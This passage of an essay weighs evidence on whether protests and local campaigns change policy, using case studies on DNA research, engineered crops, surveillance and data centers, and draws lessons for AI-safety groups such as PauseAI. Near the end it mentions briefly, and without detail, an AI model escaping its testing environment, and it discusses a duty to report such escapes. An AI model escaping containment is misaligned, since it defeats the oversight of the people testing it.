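2. Rain on one particular day has nothing to do with politics. Some places are wetter than others, so the study compared counties with similar chances of rain in April.
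3. The two groups of counties should therefore have been alike before the rallies. Their votes in 2006 and 2008 were in fact very similar.
4. If they differed afterwards, the weather on 15 April must be the reason, and the rallies are the most plausible way for it to have mattered.

They did differ afterwards. In the election of November 2010, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher where it had been dry. In a county of 100,000 people, that means about 82 more protesters in 2009 and about 1,040 more Republican votes nineteen months later. Dividing one by the other gives the effect per protester:

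1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7 votes

| Outcome | Difference where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| People active as local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | About 13% more |
| Residents who strongly supported the movement | About 6 percentage points more |
| Republican share of the 2010 vote | 1.55 percentage points higher |
| Representative's conservative voting score in 2010, out of 100 | 3 to 4 points higher |
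| Chance that a Democratic representative retired | 9.4 percentage points higher |

The difference in the voting score equals roughly one extra conservative vote out of the 24 counted. Counties that had been dry in 2009 also had much higher turnout at the next year's rallies. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then kept organising. The results would be less well explained by politicians treating crowd size as an opinion poll, since the weather is unrelated to what voters think.

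In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman was sceptical because rain falls over whole regions at once. If one storm covers 200 counties, those counties are closer to one observation than to 200. He thought the real sample size was nearer five or ten than 2,758, so a regional political trend could have coincided with the storms by chance.

The study tried to deal with this by repeating the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on those days was just as clumped but could not have affected a rally in 2009. For the Republican share of the vote, 9 percent of those dates produced a larger effect than the actual rally date. For all the outcomes combined, about 3 percent did. The evidence that the rallies mattered is therefore fairly good, but the figure of 12 or 13 votes per protester is much less certain. The figure also depends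 on the assumption that rain mattered only by shrinking the crowd, when it may have dampened the mood or kept reporters away too.

Gelman himself believed that protests can matter, for much the same reason, because they draw likely supporters further into politics. The Tea Party was unusually well placed to benefit because it had national organisations behind it, its average county rally drew about 800 people, and its supporters had an obvious party to vote for at the next election. A protest by two dozen people outside a conference in San Francisco has none of these advantages.

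### What politicians notice about a crowd

The sociologist Charles Tilly proposed that protesters impress the authorities by showing that they are respectable, united, numerous and committed. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested this on national and regional politicians in Belgium. The researchers edited television news reports of a demonstration to vary these traits, so that different politicians saw a large or small crowd, or a united or divided one.

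Size and unity were the protest features that influenced politicians most. Politicians who saw a larger or more united protest considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were more likely to act. Their existing opinions also mattered a great deal, but the researchers found no sign that sympathetic politicians responded more strongly than others to the crowd's characteristics.

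Small groups have the least control over a protest's size. Unity is easier to achieve in principle, although the London march of February 2026 combined people worried about extinction with people worried about copyright. The politicians in the experiment watched a report and, minutes later, said what they would do. Before a real vote, they would also hear from their party leaders, opponents and constituents, so the effect on their decisions is probably weaker.

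### Disruption and the radical flank

Some groups try to make up for small numbers by blocking roads or entrances, as StopAI did at OpenAI's offices. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how the public reacts to such tactics. Participants learned about protests for causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some saw moderate protests, and others saw protesters block a highway or damage property.

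Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. People tended to see the tactics as immoral and then felt they had less in common with the protesters. This happened largely regardless of participants' politics or earlier views on the issue. However, the same tactics attract publicity and put pressure on institutions, which a moderate protest may fail to do.

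A group that loses public support does not necessarily hurt the rest of its movement. The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate groups caused by the actions of more radical groups in the same cause. Support for the moderates can fall if the public blames them for what the radicals do, or rise if the public comes to see them as the reasonable alternative.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the same moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less extreme beside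 a group that used radical tactics, and participants identified with it more.

The results of the two sets of experiments are compatible. A blockade can make people dislike those who carry it out and, by comparison, think better of a group that only marches. But participants in the second set read clear descriptions of two separate groups. Outside an experiment, many people will have heard only that "AI protesters" blocked a door. The comparison can't help a moderate group that the public has never heard of or can't tell apart from the radicals.

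In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established British environmental group, and to support it more.

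That result usefully adds evidence from real events to the experiments, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the motorway protest. A United Nations climate conference took place the same month and may have drawn the same people's attention to both groups. Support for Friends of the Earth also rose only slightly overall, from about 50 to 53 percent. Neither the survey nor the experiments measured whether any government changed its policy.

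### Warnings about AI

The AI protest groups disagree about whether to talk about extinction or harms that AI already causes. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* by showing 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits.

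Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People worried much more about present harms whichever headlines they read. A few warnings about extinction therefore probably don't undermine a group's allies who focus on present harms, though the group is talking about the danger that concerns the public less. Public concern may have changed since the hacking incidents and insiders' warnings of 2026.

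Warning people about a threat can make them less likely to act on it. Magee describes two experiments in which Levine and Kline sent emails about climate change to a list of 101,451 people. Some emails included a paragraph on how climate change threatened the reader's food supply or health. These warnings moved opinion in the direction the campaign wanted, but the food warning cut the number of people who signed its petition by 15 percent, and the health warning cut it by 13 percent. Levine and Kline attribute this to people becoming less generous with their time and money when they feel threatened. It is unclear whether a warning about AI would have the same effect, since extinction is a very different threat from higher food prices.

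How a group asks may matter more than how frightening its message is. In another experiment that Magee recounts, the political scientist Hahrie Han emailed members of a healthcare campaign asking them to sign a pledge. Of those who got a standard appeal, 3.7 percent signed, compared with 11 percent of those whose email repeated something they had once written in a survey. A small group whose organisers know its members can do this easily, but the people in this experiment had already joined the campaign, and signing a pledge demands much less than attending a protest.

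### Whose views the volunteers represent

Even if citizens can influence officials, those who try may want something different from everyone else. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, examined the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-standing residents.

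About 63 percent of those who commented on proposed housing opposed it, and only about 15 percent supported it. Yet in 2010, 58 percent of the state's voters had chosen to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to build. These figures don't measure the same thing, since people can support such a law and oppose a building next door without contradiction. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a board would often misjudge its town's views if it listened only to the people who commented.

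The study is observational, and it shows who spoke rather than whether the board did what they asked. It concerns housing, where neighbours bear the noise and traffic while the people who would move in often live elsewhere and don't come to the meeting. Data centers similarly burden their neighbours while serving distant users, and the same kinds of boards decide on them.

The benefits and drawbacks of surveillance equipment both fall on people in the same city. Oakland's council approved the Flock contract even though nearly everyone who signed up to speak at the committee hearing opposed it. The council may have ignored its residents, or it may have known that many who wanted the cameras had stayed at home. A count of speakers can't show which explanation is right, but a representative survey or a ballot measure could. Ohio's votes on data centers provided such a check, and the majority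 sided with the campaigners.

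## What separated the efforts that changed policy from those that did not?

The table compares 21 of the campaigns. For each, it gives the highest level of influence to which the campaigners probably contributed, which can be lower than the level the policy reached. For example, Cambridge passed a law, but the volunteers' clearest contribution was getting the research onto the council's agenda.

| Campaign | Venue | Request | Main allies | Highest level reached | Did the result last? |
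|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council | Halt recombinant DNA work | Dissident scientists, the mayor | Agenda | Yes, in revised form |
| Ann Arbor, 1976–77 | University and city | Limit the same research | Faculty critics | Agenda | Research went ahead |
| Monterey County, 1986 | County supervisors | Stop one field test | An advocacy group suing separately | Enforcement | Company tested elsewhere in 1987 |
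| Mendocino, 2004 | Voters | Ban engineered crops | Organic growers | Adoption | Yes, but hard to enforce |
| Maui, 2014 | Voters | Halt engineered crops | None in county government | Adoption | No, it never took effect |
| Charlottesville, 2013 | City council | Ban drones locally | Rutherford Institute | Adoption, of a resolution | State law overtook it |
| Seattle, 2013 | Mayor | End police drones | ACLU | Enforcement | For at least a year |
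| Iowa City, 2013 | Council, facing a public vote | Ban traffic cameras, plate readers and drones | ACLU | Adoption | State law overtook the drone clause |
| Deer Trail, 2014 | Voters | License people to shoot drones | None | Agenda | Voters rejected it |
| Oakland, 2014 | City council | Stop a surveillance center | ACLU, EFF, a mosque | Enforcement | At least until 2016 |
| Oakland, 2015–18 | City council | Review surveillance purchases in public | ACLU | Structural change | Yes, with weak enforcement |
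| Oakland, 2025 | City council | Reject the Flock contract | The city's privacy commission | Adoption, of extra conditions | Contract unsigned in August 2026 |
| Lotus, 1990–91 | Company | Cancel a consumer database | ACLU, CPSR | Adoption | Equifax later returned to marketing data |
| Clipper petition, 1994 | White House | Withdraw the chip | Technology companies | None clear | Policy failed later, mainly for other reasons |
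| Schrems, 2013–15 | EU's highest court | Stop Facebook's data transfers | Donors | Adoption | Ruling stands, but transfers continue |
| California privacy, 2018 | Legislature, facing a public vote | Give consumers control of their data | A wealthy sponsor | Adoption | Yes |
| Wilmington, Ohio, 2026 | Voters | Block rezoning for a data center | None known | Adoption | Too early to tell |
| Ohio amendment, 2026 | Voters statewide | Ban large data centers | None known | None | Too few signatures |
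| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | US Senate | Remove it from a budget bill | Governors, Steve Bannon, advocacy groups | Adoption | Yes, as of December 2026 |
| PauseAI UK, 2025–26 | Parliament, Google DeepMind | Pause advanced AI by treaty | A few MPs | Agenda | No treaty |
| StopAI, 2024–26 | OpenAI | Ban superintelligent AI | None | None clear | No ban |

Fourteen of the 21 efforts reached adoption or a higher level, counting partial wins. That rate is probably higher than is typical, because people mostly write about campaigns that achieved something. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that William Gamson chose 53 protest groups at random from hundreds, and that 49 percent of them won most or all of the advantages they sought.

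### Six possible explanations

A group needs somebody who can legally grant its request and who will listen. Oakland's council could shrink the Domain Awareness Center with a single vote, and its members met a newcomer to the campaign within weeks. PauseAI UK got meetings too, but no MP can grant an international treaty. But reaching a decision-maker does not guarantee a win. Oakland's council had the same power over the Flock contract in 2025, heard from many opponents and approved it 7–1. Some venues are also much easier to reach than others. Iowa City's petitioners needed far fewer signatures than the sponsors of Ohio's statewide amendment.

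A decision that is already pending can help, because the group only has to ask officials to wait or refuse. Monterey's residents had this advantage when a company was ready to spray bacteria near their homes. Nobody was proposing to grow engineered crops in Mendocino, so volunteers there forced a decision by collecting signatures. In California, the privacy campaign's initiative gave legislators a deadline of 28 June. A date by which somebody has to answer seems to matter more than whether the decision was pending before the campaign began, because without a deadline officials can listen politely and do nothing.

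The evidence that narrow requests help is weaker. Iowa City's council adopted a petition that was ready to become law, but Deer Trail's voters rejected a drone-hunting proposal that was just as ready. Oakland's 2018 ordinance was broad, covering nearly any surveillance equipment an agency might buy. In a 1979 reanalysis of Gamson's data that Giugni describes, having specific and limited goals ranked only fourth among five features linked to success. The most important was not trying to displace the opponent, followed by having many allies and avoiding internal factions. Fuller notes that early labor groups had some success when they asked employers for concessions and none when they wanted workers to take over the companies. A permanent ban on superintelligent AI is closer to the takeover demand than a rule about plate readers is.

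Expert or legal allies clearly helped in Iowa City, where the ACLU's threat to sue made it riskier for the council to reject the petition. But Mendocino's volunteers won even though the statewide group that might have helped them initially opposed their idea. Ann Arbor approved the research despite objections from experts. European Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the city's mayor quietly shelved a motion after learning it would fail. Experts had raised much the same objections in Cambridge, where a moratorium passed by one vote.

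Support from both parties mattered most in the US Senate, where Democrats needed a few Republicans to defeat the ban on state AI laws. It played no part in the decisions by Lotus and the European court. Most accounts of the local campaigns hardly mention party, so it is unclear whether bipartisan support helped there. It is probably essential only where one party cannot pass a measure alone.

Volunteers who keep attending meetings may also leave behind a permanent body, as Oakland's did with the Privacy Advisory Commission. Such a body can't explain the group's win, because it is part of that win, but it may explain why a result lasts. Cambridge's committee has outlasted nearly everyone who argued over it, although an official panel, rather than persistent volunteers, had proposed most of the safeguards there. A permanent body's powers and resources also matter. The Cambridge Public Health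 Department's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) gives the city's health commissioner a seat on the committee and authorises the city manager to provide adequate staff. Oakland's commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own.

### Did size or public sympathy matter more?

Larger groups did not do better across these cases. Seven or eight volunteers were enough to read the Bay Area's council agendas, while 50,000 signatures had no clear effect on the Clipper chip. But the largest campaigns also made the most ambitious requests, usually of national governments, so the comparison is unfair to them. A larger group might well do better than a smaller one asking the same council for the same thing.

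Public sympathy matters most when the public makes the decision. Sonoma's voters rejected a ban on engineered crops in 2005 but passed one in 2016, and Wilmington's voters blocked every rezoning by a wide margin. The sponsors of Ohio's statewide amendment could not collect enough signatures, even though most Ohioans favoured at least a temporary ban on new data centers. On Maui, the measure's supporters won the vote and then lost in court. Even with public sympathy, a group still has to get its measure on the ballot and be able to defend the result.

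### Were the successful campaigns just easier?

Some of the successful efforts faced little resistance. In Charlottesville, no organised lobby for drones appeared, the resolution cost the city almost nothing, and three of the five councillors had agreed to consider a resolution before the main campaign began. The result was also one of the weakest in the table. Cambridge's council found it fairly easy to agree with its review board, whose rules let the universities continue most of their work. All but three of the 17 proposed amendments to the city's ordinance passed easily in committee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

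But easy conditions do not explain every win. In nine of the 14 campaigns that reached adoption, the officials or executives in charge had already refused the request, opposed it or decided the other way. For example, Mendocino's supervisors had declined to pass a ban, and Wilmington had approved the rezoning. Some campaigns also faced strong opposition. Opponents in Mendocino outspent the volunteers by nearly six to one, and Schrems was challenging an arrangement that thousands of American companies used.

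In seven of those nine cases, the campaigners could take the decision to somebody else or make refusal expensive.

- In Mendocino, Maui and Wilmington, they took it to the voters.
- In Iowa City and California, the threat of a public vote was enough.
- Schrems went to court.
- Lotus's critics could stop buying its spreadsheets.

Oakland in 2014 and Seattle are the exceptions, because those city governments reversed their own decisions. Seattle's mayor was running for re-election, which gave residents a different kind of leverage.

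The pattern also fits several failures. PauseAI and StopAI had no voters, court or large group of customers to turn to who could overrule an AI company. Ohio's campaigners had such a route but could not afford to use it. But a pattern found after the outcomes are known can easily be a coincidence, so it would need to be tested on other campaigns.

### Schattschneider on widening a conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in his lecture *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) that each new participant changes the balance of a conflict, whatever that participant does. A side that expects to win a conflict with few participants therefore tries to keep it private, while the losing side appeals to public authorities.

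Harvard placed its notice among the classified advertisements, which kept the dispute small, whether or not the university intended this. Oakland's volunteers widened theirs by searching consent calendars for surveillance purchases and alerting residents. Schattschneider also thought delay tends to widen a conflict by giving people time to agitate. Brian Hofer's advice to slow a project down before looking for allies relies on the same idea.

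Schattschneider's theory is less reliable about which side will benefit. He listed localism among the ideas that keep conflicts small, which would normally suit the stronger side. But in many of these cases volunteers wanted a local decision, and their better-funded opponents took the matter to a higher level of government. In March 1978, a House committee approved a bill to stop states and cities from setting their own recombinant DNA standards, according to *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research*. Harvard had lobbied for such a federal override, and the seed industry later backed state laws that overrode local rules on crops.

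The opponents of Oakland's Flock contract lost even after the conflict widened, because the contract had organised supporters too. Schattschneider predicted that new participants would change the outcome of a conflict, but not that they would always help the weaker side. His account is therefore more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one.

### Baumgartner and Jones on choosing a venue

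*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) outlined a book about how powerful industries such as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco can lose. An industry is safest when a friendly institution makes the decisions and the public views its product favourably. In 1955, Americans expected nuclear power to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they considered it dangerous. Opponents can look for a venue where officials already see the issue differently.

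Monterey's residents did this with the frost bacteria. The EPA treated the test as a pesticide question, while the county supervisors could treat it as a question about land near people's homes. Oakland's officials had presented their surveillance center as protection against terrorism and disasters, but the volunteers persuaded the council to consider it as a threat to residents' privacy.

*Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, a study of campaigns over Canadian forests, found that choosing a venue can involve more experimentation and less calculation than the theory suggests, and that groups choose venues partly to suit their own needs and identities. Mendocino's founders fit the first finding, since they tried the supervisors before turning to the voters. As an example of the second, a protest group might keep protesting because its members joined to protest, even if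 a court or regulator would be a better venue.

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones also explain why one local victory may lead to many. They describe a process of positive feedback, in which officials copy decisions made elsewhere and each change makes the next more likely. After Cambridge passed its ordinance in 1977, Berkeley, Emeryville, Princeton and Amherst passed similar laws, and Maryland and New York made state rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*. The wave of cancelled plate-reader contracts in 2026 looks similar.

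Baumgartner and Jones contrast positive feedback with negative feedback, in which a push in one direction provokes a push back, and say that the two do not operate at the same time on the same issue. The campaigns over engineered crops are hard to reconcile with that claim. Between 2004 and 2006, Trinity, Marin and Santa Cruz copied Mendocino's ban, while other Californian counties passed resolutions supporting genetic engineering and states passed laws against local bans. Baumgartner and Jones could answer that counties and state legislatures are separate venues, but that would make the theory less useful to a campaigner, who needs to know whether winning in one county will help or hurt in the next.

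### Political opportunity

Theories of political opportunity hold that a group's chances depend on its surroundings, including how open the government is and whether powerful people are willing to help. Meyer's *Protest and Political Opportunities* (2004) lists 11 studies that compared opportunity with other explanations. Five supported it, four contradicted it and two had mixed results. Only two of the 11 tried to explain changes in policy, and their findings conflicted.

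The study that supported the theory examined organisations of homeless people in American cities. Fuller reports that the successful ones either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption and worked in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both the allies and the agency, its tactics made no difference. This suggests there may be no single best tactic for volunteers to copy.

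Oakland's results count against the simple version of the theory, in which more open institutions improve a group's chances by themselves. The volunteers won in 2014, when they had no official body to work through, but lost the vote in 2025, when the city had a privacy commission, a public review process and a law that favoured scrutiny.

Supporters of the theory could reply, probably correctly, that other circumstances had changed, because the police were short of officers and the contract had organised backers. But the more circumstances researchers count as opportunities, the harder the theory is to disprove. Meyer quotes an earlier warning that the concept could become "a sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement. Kolb adds that the main theories of social movements were built to explain how movements arise and develop, not whether they change policy.

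The conditions that help a group recruit can also weaken its influence. Meyer found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons attracted the most support when government policy was especially hostile, which was also when they were least likely to get what they wanted. A sudden increase in membership may therefore be a sign that people are alarmed, but not that officials are ready to act.

### What a fair sample would look like

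The 21 campaigns are too few to separate these explanations. All but two took place in the United States, and most are included because somebody chose to write about them. The possible causes also overlap. In 2014, Oakland's volunteers had a reachable council, a pending decision and legal allies, and they kept showing up, so it is impossible to tell from their success which factor mattered most.

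Studying only well-known campaigns also leaves out the places where the same conditions produced no campaign. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam recommends starting instead with all the communities that might have mobilised, whether or not they did.

A researcher studying surveillance equipment could list every California council that considered buying plate readers in a given year, since councils there must publish their agendas. The researcher would record whether anyone objected, what the objectors wanted, who helped them and how the council voted, then check again five years later. Many entries would probably show no opposition. The Institute for Justice's list of 284 ended contracts can't replace such a sample because it leaves out the places that kept their cameras. Even a list based on agendas would miss groups that gave up before an item reached a council.

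McAdam and the sociologist Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects that required a federal environmental review. Only one community produced an opposition movement, and it was tame and short-lived. That community held 24 of the 28 protests in the sample. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs.

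In *Does Opposition Matter?*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) compared project outcomes and found that a community's failure to mobilise was enough on its own to explain why regulators approved a project. Mobilisation contributed to rejections only in combination with other conditions. It had the weakest connection with whether a company eventually built the project, which depended more on the energy market. However, some communities that did not mobilise may have wanted the project, so the approvals do not prove that protest would have stopped it.

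Other datasets are larger but less suitable. *Conflicted transitions* (2022) covers 130 disputes over energy infrastructure in seven regions of Asia, Europe and North America, and records the tactics and outcomes. Its cases are much less concentrated in the United States, but it includes only places where people objected. Gamson's sample was random but included only groups that had already organised, and Giugni cites critics who objected that many of them were trade unions.

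The 41 local votes on data centers in November 2026 come closer to a fair comparison of successful and failed efforts than most collections of cases on new technologies, because they include a measure that lost. But only one did, and the list leaves out every petition that failed to reach the ballot.

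## What follows for people who campaign on AI?

Most of the wins in this history came from a council, a county's voters or a company that depended on its customers' goodwill. Frontier AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make some, but not all, of these routes less useful.

Developers can train a model wherever they have the computers, and no town council has authority over it. So twenty people at a council meeting can't do to a model what Oakland's volunteers did to a surveillance center. They can still influence what a town does control, such as where a data center is built or which software its police buy.

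National governments and a few companies make the main decisions about AI. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people, so one constituent's letter probably counts for less than it would with a state legislator. States have some power too, as the laws in California and New York show, but the industry has asked Congress to override them. Seed companies used the same tactic against counties, so the history of preemption largely applies to AI.

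Foreign rivals are a newer problem. Mendocino's ban could keep engineered crops out of the county whatever other places grew, but an American pause would not prevent a catastrophe if a foreign company built the dangerous model instead. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Foreign competition makes the earlier bans a poor guide to an AI pause. It matters much less for rules on reporting or whistleblowers, which don't require a company to stop work.

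The gravest harms from AI are still forecasts. The harms that worried Cambridge in 1976 were also forecasts, and the city still passed a law. Its review board let the research go ahead and asked for monitoring that might reveal a problem early. That approach works if the first accidents are small. People who think the first serious failure might cause human extinction are less willing to wait for evidence. Legislators, however, have responded more readily to harm that has already happened, including teenagers' suicides and an AI model's escape from its testing environment.

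### Do voters care enough to vote on AI?

Most Americans agree with the campaigners about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

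Far fewer people name AI as a main issue in their vote than think it is developing too fast. In October AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterms. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85 percent named the economy, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the Iran war and 35 percent AI. Even if everyone who named AI also thought it was developing too fast, another 29 percent of adults would think so without counting AI among their main issues, going by the two surveys together.

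Even 35 percent may overstate how decisive AI was, because people could name several issues. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16 percent named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues. Those staffers may have been right at the time, but if they have been slow to notice the change since, they would learn something new from a few constituent calls.

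Data centers seem to matter to more voters than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters. Most Republicans opposed having one built in their area, yet they still voted mainly for Republicans. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, but the result suggests that party loyalty usually outweighed the issue. To pressure a politician, a campaign needs people who would change their vote, and they are probably far fewer than the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast.

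### Preparing for a crisis

PauseAI's leaders think AI campaigns lack a group of voters that politicians can see and count. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a policy expert giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on AI risk. The member believes it but does nothing, because no constituents have written to her about AI and acting would mean a fight with a growing industry. They argue that the same briefing would work if she had been hearing from worried voters for six months.

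They think a treaty to pause AI needs five conditions:

1. enough visible public support to make signing it politically rewarding
2. agreement among experts and leaders that a pause is the responsible course
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
5. people who can turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI offers to work on the first, third and fifth before a crisis comes, and leaves the others mainly to scientists and policy organisations.

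A sceptic can object that the plan depends on an accident bad enough to alarm governments but mild enough to leave them time to act. A frightened government might also take control of AI development and speed it up. Da Rui and Fournes reply that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, even if a pause never happens. Their reply is reasonable, but it means people should judge PauseAI partly by whether it helps to pass smaller measures, and so far it has had little success with those.

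The third condition looks the hardest to meet. Campaigners can't organise freely in China, and PauseAI had no organised presence anywhere in Asia when its leaders set out this plan. They point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that a 2025 Chinese government framework lists loss of control among the dangers it tracks. But they also mention reports that Beijing was preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. The warnings and the framework are some evidence that China might negotiate, but not that volunteers elsewhere could persuade it to.

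### Smaller demands and wider coalitions

Some volunteers lobby for a single clause in a bill, as PauseAI's British chapter did with its cybersecurity amendment. Legislators hear little from constituents about most clauses, and a clause added to a bill that is likely to pass anyway can become law with it. Da Rui and Fournes doubt that a movement can grow this way, because it cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". A weak clause might also let politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. But a group of twenty can ask for a clause without rallying a movement, and a modest law can create an agency and a flow of information that later campaigners can use.

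Pull the Plug starts with harms that AI already causes, which gives it more potential supporters. A computer scientist who commented on the Quinnipiac University Poll said Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm" than about AI itself threatening humans. Humans in Control wants an international agreement instead, but it joined unions and consumer advocates in October's walkout, so it also seems to see value in a broad coalition.

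Some partners in such a coalition may get what they want and leave. Nurses could win protection for their jobs, or artists payment for their work, without any new limit on frontier AI. PauseAI's leaders also want to keep their distance from general hostility to AI, although their British chapter has marched with Pull the Plug. Child safety advocates, musicians' allies and believers in states' rights helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 without needing to share a reason, because they only had to block it. A coalition that wants a new law has to agree on what the law should say.

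People who want to slow AI by opposing data centers already have public opinion on their side. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 percent of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, while 8 percent liked them. But developers can build elsewhere or try to win residents over. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies promised to pay for the electricity and reduce the local environmental damage. A company that kept those promises could satisfy many residents and still train any model it wanted.

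Supporters of delay can argue that it gives governments more time to write rules, but this helps only if governments use that time and developers don't build in another country instead.

### Holding companies to their word, or leaving it to experts

Campaigners can also press companies to keep promises they have already made, as PauseAI's British chapter did with its letter to Google. A company that has made a promise has already accepted the principle, so campaigners only have to show that its conduct doesn't match. They have more statements to cite now that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But a company can rewrite a voluntary promise, and others may learn to promise less. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the promise a legal duty, as California did when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several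 companies had previously done by choice.

Others would leave AI policy to experts and company insiders. They have a good argument, because incidents and insiders' warnings probably did more than protests to prompt the stronger bills in Congress. Experts can also draft rules that work and are less likely to alienate officials.

PauseAI's leaders answer with the invented story of the politician who was convinced but did nothing, which resembles their conversation with Saskia Bricmont in Brussels. California's SB 1047 is better evidence for their view, since the governor vetoed it even though it was fairly moderate and had expert backing. But Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier international moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without strong public backing. They think a moratorium on AI would need that backing because companies and governments have much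 stronger reasons to continue. Politicians can also listen to experts without public pressure, such as after an alarming event, though public pressure may then affect how much they are willing to do.

### Can a public campaign make things worse?

Critics worry that public campaigns will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Democrats and Republicans already differ, but Labow reports that majorities of both, 76 percent and 54 percent, think AI is developing too fast. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, since 23 percent of adults said they trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

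Data centers divide the parties more. Kiley and colleagues found that 75 percent of Democratic voters disliked officials who supported local data centers, compared with 44 percent of Republican voters. Small volunteer groups probably did little to cause that gap, because President Trump and Senate candidates have far larger audiences. But a group that endorsed one party's candidates could make it harder for the other party's politicians to agree with it.

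Another fear is that a badly run campaign will make the experts look foolish by association. Da Rui and Fournes take this seriously. They worry about violence by people linked to PauseAI, news coverage that treats the group as opposed to all technology, and local chapters that drift from its aims. Their safeguards include a code of conduct and a licence to use PauseAI's name, which the central organisation can withdraw. These rules help control chapters, but they can't stop a stranger from bringing a threatening sign to a protest.

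Campaigners sometimes write bad rules, as they did in Humboldt's first ban on engineered crops. But expert help doesn't guarantee a law that works. Oakland's surveillance ordinance was hard to enforce even though ACLU lawyers had probably supplied the template. Cambridge's lay review board took its time and produced workable rules. These cases suggest giving amateurs time and legal help, and checking who will enforce the result.

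### Two demands, step by step

Suppose 20 volunteers live in an American state that has no AI safety law. They could campaign for an international pause on training more powerful models, or they could ask the state to require developers to report any incident in which a model escapes from its testing environment. The table lists, in a plausible order, who would have to agree to each.

| Step | International pause | Reporting duty in one state |
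|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American president and China's leaders agree to negotiate | A legislator agrees to sponsor a bill |
| 2 | Negotiators agree on what to stop and how to check | A committee approves the bill |
| 3 | Other countries that could host the training join | Both chambers pass it |
| 4 | Two-thirds of the US Senate approves the treaty, and other countries ratify it | The governor signs it |
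| 5 | Congress passes a law that binds American companies | A state agency sets up a reporting system |
| 6 | Inspectors check that countries and companies comply | Developers file reports, and the agency checks them |

The president could avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president could abandon that more easily than a treaty. In December 2026 the pause was stuck at the first step. Twenty people have almost no influence on that step, beyond adding slightly to the public support PauseAI is trying to build. Apart from the president, the first people on the list whom they elect are their two senators, at step four. The average state has nearly seven million people, so each senator would have many other constituents to consider.

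For the reporting duty, the volunteers could influence the first step themselves by finding a sponsor and offering a draft. At the second step, they could focus on one undecided committee member. Going by the Michigan experiment, about 20 calls from constituents might raise the chance of a yes vote by 11 or 12 percentage points. If all 20 volunteers lived in that member's district and the committee was otherwise evenly split, their calls might change the outcome about one time in nine.

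That estimate is generous, because AI companies would probably lobby against the bill. The volunteers would have much less influence over the full chambers and the governor. After the bill passed, they could check whether the agency published any reports, work of the kind Oakland's volunteers did well. Congress could also override the state law later.

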